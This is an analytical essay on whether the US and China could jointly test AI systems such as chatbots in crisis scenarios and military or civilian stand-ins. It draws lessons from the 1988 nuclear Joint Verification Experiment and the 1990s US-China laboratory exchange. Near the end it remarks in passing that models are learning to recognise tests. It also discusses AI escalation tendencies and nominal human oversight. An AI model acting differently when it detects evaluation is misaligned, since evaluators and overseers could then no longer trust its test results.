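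The most serious objection is that a staff officer would not give a model multiple-choice questions. Jensen and colleagues chose that format to make runs easy to compare, and they say it is not meant to reproduce real use. An armed force would probably retrain a public model on its own doctrine, connect it to intelligence reports and ask it for several plans. Jensen and colleagues expect such training to change a model's preferences. Their results are a good reason not to put an untested chatbot into a headquarters, but they don't show what US or Chinese headquarters have installed.

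A Chinese official might also object to the source. WBHM's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* reports that the CSIS laboratory's AI work has had Pentagon funding. The nuclear questions and answers are public, which partly answers the objection, because a university in Beijing could rerun the benchmark without asking anyone. It could also translate the questions into Chinese, which would add something new.

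### Agreeing on what the words mean

Rerunning the questions would soon raise a problem of definitions. The 2025 benchmark, for instance, treats a cyberattack as a middle option, below the use of force. A Chinese team that counted it as force would get a different escalation rate from the same answers.

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's security centre, CISS, have worked on such terms in a Track II dialogue since 2019. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the teams discussed the first six entries of a glossary in Munich in February 2024: weapons systems, unmanned systems, autonomy and automation, autonomous weapons systems, lethality, and human-machine interaction. They compared the definitions their governments had already published, so that each side could see where the other's meaning differed, and did not try to write shared ones.

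This aim was modest but practical, because unofficial experts cannot change a government's definition and a compromise that neither military used would help nobody. *Preventing Blind Trust* (Modern Diplomacy, 2025) reports that by October 2025 there was still no finished glossary that both sides accepted, and that the two countries could read "meaningful" or "appropriate" human control differently. Two test teams could manage without a common definition if they marked every answer under both countries' definitions and reported two scores, which would at least show how much of their disagreement came from the definitions.

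### Why the Shenzhen understanding is hard to test

The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen in November 2026, as Bessent described it, is similarly ambiguous. The Straits Times quotes him as saying that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that the technology makes, and, in the same interview, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover a missile defence system choosing which incoming missile to shoot down, but the second probably would not. Since no written statement contains either version, testers would have to decide which decisions require human involvement and what involvement means.

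Even if the pledge were clearly worded, they could not test it by examining a model, because whether a person makes the decision depends on staffing, training and orders. An operator can also turn off an approval step after the inspectors leave. In a reply to Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Colin Kahl, an American member of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, describes a "double-distinguishability problem". AI software with military uses may sit on civilian networks as well as military ones, and an observer can hardly tell a drone that carries it from one that doesn't. An inspection thorough enough to find out could expose the inspected system's weaknesses.

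A human can also be present without controlling anything. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese member of the dialogue, writes that in many systems nominally under human control, the person does little more than give formal approval. He wants governments to demonstrate that the control is real. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warned VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations if nobody had defined which decisions people must make.

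Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, recalls a case in which human judgment mattered. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear attack, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Horowitz worries about automation bias, in which people trust a machine so much that they stop looking for its mistakes. An officer in Petrov's position who had seen an AI system give a thousand correct warnings might believe a false one.

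Testers can measure how much control a human operator has. In a hypothetical exercise, an officer reviews 100 recommendations, ten of which contain errors planted by the testers. If the officer approves nine of those ten, human review is providing very little control over the system. Each military could run such an exercise at home, as practice H implies it should. Neither would want to publish the result, because the other side would learn how easily it could fool the operators.

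### Civilian stand-ins

The two countries could avoid most of the secrecy by testing civilian systems that resemble military ones. However, military testing practices are strong reasons to be cautious about the results. If a military has to retest its own system after moving it to a different sea, it can hardly rely on a test of another system built for another purpose.

| Stand-in | What the teams could learn about each other | What they would not learn |
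|---|---|---|
| Search-and-rescue drone: finding people in the water | How each side weighs missed people against false alarms | How a targeting system performs against camouflage |
| Ship navigation: avoiding collisions | How each side tests the ordinary rules of the sea | Whether a warship follows them in a crisis |
| Public chat model: advice in an invented crisis | What each side counts as escalation | What a retrained military model recommends |
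| Rescue dispatchers: catching planted errors | How each side measures human supervision | How well soldiers supervise weapons |

A good test result for the rescue drone could mislead, because it would show almost nothing about how the same software would perform in a weapon. Suppose the software gives every object in the water a score, and the crew checks anything above a chosen cut-off. With a low cut-off, it might find 99 of 100 swimmers but also send the crew to 300 floating crates. A rescue service would accept that, since a false alarm wastes only fuel and time. If the software picked targets, each false alarm could kill a fisherman, so a responsible military would choose a much higher cut-off and miss more real targets. An enemy would also try to deceive the software, whereas swimmers don't hide from rescuers. The two teams would still learn how each other chooses and justifies a cut-off.

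Testing public models in crisis scenarios seems closer to testing real military systems, because an armed force might build its own system on a public model. A fault in the public model is a reason to look for the same fault in the military version. Finding no fault doesn't show that the military version is free of it, because retraining could introduce a tendency to escalate as well as remove one. Officials should never cite a good score from such a test as evidence about a fielded system.

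Ship navigation is the most useful stand-in for military AI in joint tests. Warships and ferries follow the same ordinary collision rules, so the test covers a task that a military system has to perform. Each navy can also watch how the other's uncrewed ships behave at sea without seeing their software. If a Chinese vessel repeatedly turned the wrong way in a crossing that both teams had tested, American sailors would notice, and the two sides would have a shared example to discuss. Watching the vessel navigate would reveal nothing about its weapons, and a navy could load different software in a crisis.

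### Whether to start with military AI

CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) argues that military AI is the most tractable subject for the two governments because both want to avoid unintended escalation. Mutual distrust over COVID-19 and Chinese surveillance complicates talks on misuse, and the two countries' companies compete fiercely. Uncrewed ships from the two countries could collide at any time, and the governments should agree beforehand on how to tell an accident from an attack. Some critics fear that China would ignore an agreement while the United States kept it. CNAS replies that the United States already has a policy on military AI and can promote it without limiting its own forces, but concedes that China's record on earlier commitments, including a 2015 cybersecurity deal, calls for vigilance.

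The 2024 CNAS commentary on sharing civilian testing standards took the opposite view, that negotiations would be more candid if they left out security matters. Xiao Qian, a Chinese member of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, also wants the two countries to mark off the areas where they can't cooperate and begin with less sensitive ones, such as safety principles and best practices.

The arguments conflict less than they appear to, because the 2026 case is for discussing military AI, not testing it jointly. As with biological misuse, discussion reveals much less than a joint test would. Kahl's suggestions also involve communication without joint testing. He proposes that the two countries exchange testing principles and documents about their processes, but no code, and that they notify each other of exercises that use AI and report the safety lessons afterwards.

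The two governments should therefore keep military systems out of a first joint test while letting military officials learn from it. Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, which could build on the existing US–China talks about maritime incidents. The officers in those talks would be a sensible audience for a civilian navigation test because they already deal with ships that come too close to each other.

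## Two nuclear precedents

Rival states have collaborated on technology far more dangerous than a chatbot, and the outcomes are known in two cases. In 1988, American and Soviet teams each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, and the treaty the two countries were trying to rescue came into force two years later. In the 1990s, American and Chinese weapons laboratories worked together on protecting nuclear material, until accusations of spying ended the exchange.

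### The dispute over measuring explosions

The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water did not limit underground tests, as a participant in later talks recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76* (2007). In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground weapons tests at 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. A companion treaty in 1976 covered explosions for peaceful purposes. More than a decade later, neither treaty was in force, because the two governments could not agree on how to check each other's tests. The Reagan administration believed some Soviet tests had probably exceeded the limit, but the Soviet government denied this.

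The Soviet Union wanted to measure yields with seismic instruments, which can stand thousands of kilometres from the explosion. Seismologists read off a magnitude, m, and convert it to a yield, Y, with a curve of the form

m = a + b log₁₀ Y

The value of a depends on the rock. Hot rock deep beneath the Nevada test site weakens the waves more than the colder rock beneath Semipalatinsk, the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so the same bomb registers a larger magnitude at the Soviet site. If, for illustration, b is 0.8 and the difference is 0.3 magnitude units, an American who applied the Nevada curve to a Soviet test would overestimate its yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.8), or about 2.4. A lawful 100-kiloton test would look like a 240-kiloton violation.

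Washington preferred a method called CORRTEX, which measures an explosion's yield at the test site. Technicians lower a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads through the rock, and electrical pulses sent along the cable show how fast it is getting shorter. A bigger explosion drives the shock wave faster, so technicians can calculate the yield from its speed. In a statement preserved by the American Presidency Project, the White House called CORRTEX the most accurate technique available. But it requires a country to let its rival's technicians work next to one of its nuclear bombs.

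### Two explosions in four weeks

The two foreign ministers, George Shultz and Eduard Shevardnadze, agreed in principle on an experiment in September 1987 but could not settle on which of two measurement methods to use. In December, before the experiment began, they decided to allow both. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests* reported that each side could measure one or two explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons at the other's site, and that any method that proved accurate would go into the verification rules for the two treaties.

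The Joint Verification Experiment's first explosion, code-named Kearsarge, took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and the second at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Kearsarge cost $25 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*, and an Energy Department manager said its only purpose was to demonstrate the monitors. Holding a separate test for this was sensible, because Soviet visitors would have had much more to spy on at a test of a new warhead.

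In the first instant of an explosion, the CORRTEX cable can pick up electrical signals that reveal something about the bomb's design, so the teams used protective devices to keep those signals out of the visitors' recordings.

Both sides still learned new information. An American quoted by the Los Angeles Times said that his side had never seen Soviet yields before, and that rock cores from Semipalatinsk gave it its first Soviet geological data. Such data can improve seismic estimates of every other test at the same site, past or future. The Soviet Union knowingly disclosed it so that the experiment could take place.

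On the day of the second explosion, the White House said the experiment had shown CORRTEX to be effective and non-intrusive, and that Moscow should now accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988). The announcement left very little time to compare results. Sykes and Ekstrom, in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, later gave some support to the Soviet side's seismic method. Using seismic data alone, they estimated the Semipalatinsk explosion at 113 kilotons, very close to the on-site measurements. They concluded that this match supported earlier findings about the size of past Soviet tests and about compliance with the treaty.

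The estimate had an uncertainty factor of 1.28 at the 68% level, which puts the yield between about 88 and 145 kilotons. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there was still about a one in eight chance that a test with that reading had exceeded 150 kilotons. Washington could therefore reasonably argue for measuring large tests on site, and Moscow could reasonably argue that seismology worked. The verification rules the two governments agreed in 1990 allowed both methods, and the treaty came into force that December.

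### The experiment and the thaw

The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes the experiment as a product of the thaw that followed Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 and credits it with making ratification possible. Both claims are plausible. In December 1987, relations were good enough for Reagan and Gorbachev to sign a treaty abolishing a whole class of missiles, but goodwill alone had not produced the agreed way to measure yields that the older testing treaty still needed.

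The negotiators still needed almost two more years after the second explosion. By the time the treaty came into force, the Berlin Wall had fallen and the Cold War was nearly over, so the two governments might well have found another way to finish it.

Participants valued the personal contact most. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, said the main result was the chance to talk with American nuclear physicists, which he ranked above the measuring procedures. Evgeny Avrorin, a senior Soviet weapons scientist, recalled an American at Semipalatinsk who told him he could no longer imagine the two countries starting a war. These recollections may not be representative, because they come from people who enjoyed the work and went on to do more of it, and nobody surveyed the colleagues who stayed at home.

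Their later work is better evidence. Mikhailov became Russia's atomic energy minister, and from 1992 American and Russian weapons laboratories worked together to secure nuclear material after the Soviet collapse. That work was harder and more sensitive than the 1988 experiment, and it involved some of the same people and institutions. The collapse gave both countries an urgent reason to cooperate, but some of the participants already knew each other.

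### The laboratory exchange with China

American and Chinese weapons scientists had also met before their governments set up a programme. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) traces the contacts back to the late 1970s. Hecker directed Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, from 1986 to 1997 and was the exchange's leading American advocate. In 1982 one of his predecessors, Harold Agnew, became the first Westerner to visit China's test site at Lop Nur. He walked through the tunnels and took some rock home for Los Alamos to analyse. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2026), what American visitors learned about the tunnels' geology and depth later helped the United States estimate the yields of Chinese bombs more precisely.

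The formal exchange began in July 1994 with a request from the State Department. China had missed most of the arms-control work that the other nuclear powers had done since the 1950s. Washington wanted it to join a complete ban on nuclear tests, and worried about possible Chinese nuclear exports to Pakistan. Prindle managed the China projects at Sandia, another American weapons laboratory. Her 1998 paper, *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*, lists the aims that the two sides agreed on: technical help for arms control, more trust through shared information about how each ran its nuclear facilities, and lasting professional relationships.

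Even at its peak, the programme paid for the equivalent of only two full-time scientists at each of three American laboratories, and no money went to China. Officials from several departments approved every topic in advance. Hecker had wanted to begin with basic science and work up to the safety of nuclear weapons, but the State Department limited the programme to safeguards and preventing the spread of weapons. He thinks this limit is why the Americans lost the close ties they had built with Chinese weapons designers.

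Friendly contact did not make China's weapons programme very open. Hecker visited its main laboratory in October 1994 and only later learned that his hosts had carried out a nuclear test that week.

China was also careful about subjects that seemed harmless. In 1996 the Americans proposed that both countries study the seismic waves from mine blasts, so that monitors could distinguish them from nuclear tests. The Chinese institute that had run the country's nuclear tests refused because it feared the data would help others calculate the yields of past tests. The dispute over Nevada and Semipalatinsk had shown that this fear was reasonable. AI test results that seem harmless could likewise reveal something about a system that neither country meant to discuss.

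### The demonstration at a civilian institute

The exchange's main joint project was a week-long demonstration of ways to keep nuclear material from being stolen or lost. It took place in the summer of 1998 at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, just outside Beijing, in a vault containing real nuclear material. (Prindle, writing beforehand, expected it in July, while Hecker dates it to June.)

The Chinese side provided the vault, the nuclear material and neutron counters, which measure how much material a container holds without anyone opening it. The Americans brought intrusion sensors, a computer that controlled entry and displayed alarms, and inventory software. Scientists from both sides had first worked together at each other's laboratories to agree on the specifications. The scientists wanted to show Chinese officials how these technologies could work as a single system.

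Prindle gives no reason for the choice of site, but using a civilian institute clearly helped protect secrets. Its president told Hecker in 1994 that it did no defence work, and it had not been involved in weapons research since 1970. Scientists from China's weapons academy could take part and learn the methods without letting Americans into a weapons store. The demonstration was therefore similar to a joint test of an open-weight chatbot, in which the system is harmless but the testers also work on more sensitive systems.

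However, the Americans could not see whether the weapons academy used the methods at its own facilities. Hecker believes the cooperation improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites, including military ones, but he admits that the Americans lost direct contact, so they are not sure how much the military adopted.

### The allegations in the Cox Report

By then Congress was investigating China. In June 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee of five Republicans and four Democrats under Christopher Cox, partly because two satellite makers, Loral and Hughes, had allegedly passed technical information to China. The committee widened its inquiry in October to cover the weapons laboratories. According to the Congressional Research Service, it adopted its report unanimously that December. The public version, released in May 1999, made headlines mainly for the part on the laboratories.

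According to the Arms Control Association's *Cox Report Overview*, the committee's main nuclear charge was that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons. Most of the public evidence came from a Chinese agent who walked into a CIA office in Taiwan in 1995 and handed over a classified Chinese document with details of the W-88, an American submarine warhead.

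*The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program* (Di Capua, 1999) quotes the committee's main passages on the laboratory exchange. The committee alleged that senior Chinese weapons scientists had visited American laboratories to collect intelligence, that visits made it easier to pick out American scientists to approach, and that the Chinese had misled their hosts about their aims. But the quoted passages do not identify any warhead secret that passed through the exchange.

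| Contact | The allegation | What came out |
|---|---|---|
| Spying on warheads | China stole American weapons designs | A government panel agreed that China had obtained classified information by spying, but could not trace it all to a source |
| Satellite launches | American companies gave away information useful for missiles | Loral paid a $14 million fine and Hughes $32 million |
| Laboratory exchange | Visitors gathered intelligence and picked out people to approach | No public evidence that the exchange helped China's weapons programme |

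The fullest rebuttal came from Stanford, where Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999) pointed out in *The Cox Committee Report* that the committee used the same label for the loose contacts of the 1980s and the tightly managed programme of the 1990s. The committee also did not clearly separate either from visits about particle physics, which has nothing to do with weapons. Chinese visitors in the 1990s programme had not entered any classified area except the director's office, as a courtesy. American delegations to China travelled as a group, brought their own interpreters and reported to counterintelligence officers when they returned. Panofsky added in *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation* that the committee had not tried to weigh losses against benefits.

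The rebuttal is also biased, because Di Capua, who wrote its chapter on the exchange, handled Chinese affairs at the Livermore weapons laboratory and was defending a programme he worked on. But the dates support him, since the agent produced his document in 1995 and the exchange's first workshops took place in 1996. The dates are weaker evidence in defence of the earlier contacts, because Chinese weapons scientists had visited Los Alamos in 1988 and in February 1994.

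A panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the damage for the director of central intelligence and took a middle position. It concluded that Chinese spying had probably sped up parts of China's weapons work. It listed contacts with scientists among the possible sources, along with espionage, publications and China's own research, but could not say how much each had contributed. It advised the government to study the value of laboratory contacts before ending them. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, quoted by the Arms Control Association, said China had never stolen nuclear secrets from any country.

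The publicity made such distinctions hard to maintain. In March 1999 the government fired Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American scientist at Los Alamos, two days after a New York Times story about spying there. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, and he eventually pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information. Hecker considers Lee's security violations serious, but says nobody has proved the sensational charges of Chinese spying at Los Alamos.

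He also believes Chinese visitors cared less about particular secrets than about how American laboratories trained people, ran experiments and checked computer models against the results. China later rebuilt its weapons academy along similar lines. Students and researchers returning from American universities probably taught the academy much more than the exchange did, but security at classified sites could not have protected that kind of knowledge. This weakens the case for joint work on AI, because a test meant to compare methods would deliberately share some of it.

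### How the exchange ended

China stopped the work first. In February 1999, a month after the committee's main conclusions became known, Chinese agencies told the Americans that new projects on verifying the test ban would have to wait for a "more propitious time". Visits and meetings then stopped one by one. Congress and US government agencies also strongly discouraged further contact.

Starting in 2004, Hecker tried to revive the exchange. The general in charge of China's weapons research wanted a letter from the US Energy Department saying that the earlier cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Linton Brooks, the official responsible for American nuclear weapons, could get agreement in Washington that it had been legal, but not that it had been beneficial. Hecker's Chinese colleagues told him that the wording mattered because many Chinese had believed the Cox Report too.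 Scientists whom the state honoured as pioneers had found that even their relatives suspected them of copying American bombs.

Work with the civilian institute resumed more easily. The two countries held another demonstration there in 2005 and secured radioactive material near the 2008 Olympic venues in Beijing. In 2014 the nuclear analyst Hui Zhang called for the laboratory exchange to resume with "less sensitive activities", according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014). Hecker says the laboratory exchange has still not recovered.

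### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The explosion at Semipalatinsk shook the ground by a definite amount, so American and Soviet scientists could compare two independent methods of measuring the same event. A chatbot's error rate, by contrast, depends on the questions, the prompts and the people marking the answers, so two teams have no single true value to converge on. A government can also hide a model, which it could not do with a 100-kiloton explosion.

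AI testers have one advantage over the nuclear teams, who could set off each bomb only once. Both countries' testers can rerun an open-weight model as often as they like.

The 1988 experiment also served a treaty that already set a limit of 150 kilotons, and the two sides had promised to adopt whatever methods worked. No American or Chinese decision about AI depends on the results of a joint test. The nearest substitute would be modest, such as an agreed method for testing commercial chatbots or a definition that officials could use in the new incident channel.

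Another difference is that private companies own the leading American models, whereas in 1988 each government owned its bomb and test site and could order its scientists to cooperate. The two governments could test an open-weight model without permission, but they could not count on its developer to explain a strange result.

AI models change faster than the nuclear process moved. Nine months passed between the December agreement and the second explosion, and the treaty took another two years. The delay did not make CORRTEX obsolete, because it measures a shock wave in rock and works much the same whatever the bomb's design. CAISI's first DeepSeek report and its report on V4 Pro were only eight months apart, but the model had changed completely. A joint finding about one model would soon be out of date. Agreed methods should last longer, though they also need revision as models learn to recognise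 tests.

### The arguments on each side

The best argument for applying the precedents to AI is that the rivals of 1988 did not need to trust each other first. They suspected cheating, and much of their dispute was about how to measure explosions. They settled it by running both methods on the same explosion, using equipment and careful planning to protect secrets. DeepSeek and CAISI have a similar disagreement about whether a model is two months behind or eight. If two governments could compare methods at a nuclear test, they should be able to compare them on a model that anyone can download.

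The best argument against joint testing is that the quality of the technical work did not decide the outcome in either case. The 1988 experiment succeeded when both leaders already wanted a treaty. The exchange with China was cautious and apparently secure, and its main demonstration avoided military sites, but it collapsed over accusations that mostly concerned other matters. Relations over AI today look more like those of 1999. American agencies have accused Chinese companies of copying models on a huge scale, and Hecker compares a recent congressional report on the Energy Department's research ties with China to the Cox Report. A hostile committee could link a joint chatbot test to the alleged copying without showing that the test had leaked anything.

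The first argument is convincing on whether the two countries could run a test, and the second is convincing on whether their cooperation would survive a scandal. The organisers could prepare for a scandal by agreeing at the start on a short public record of what each side showed the other and what each gained. A letter with similar content might have restarted the laboratory exchange in 2004, but by then nobody in Washington would sign it.
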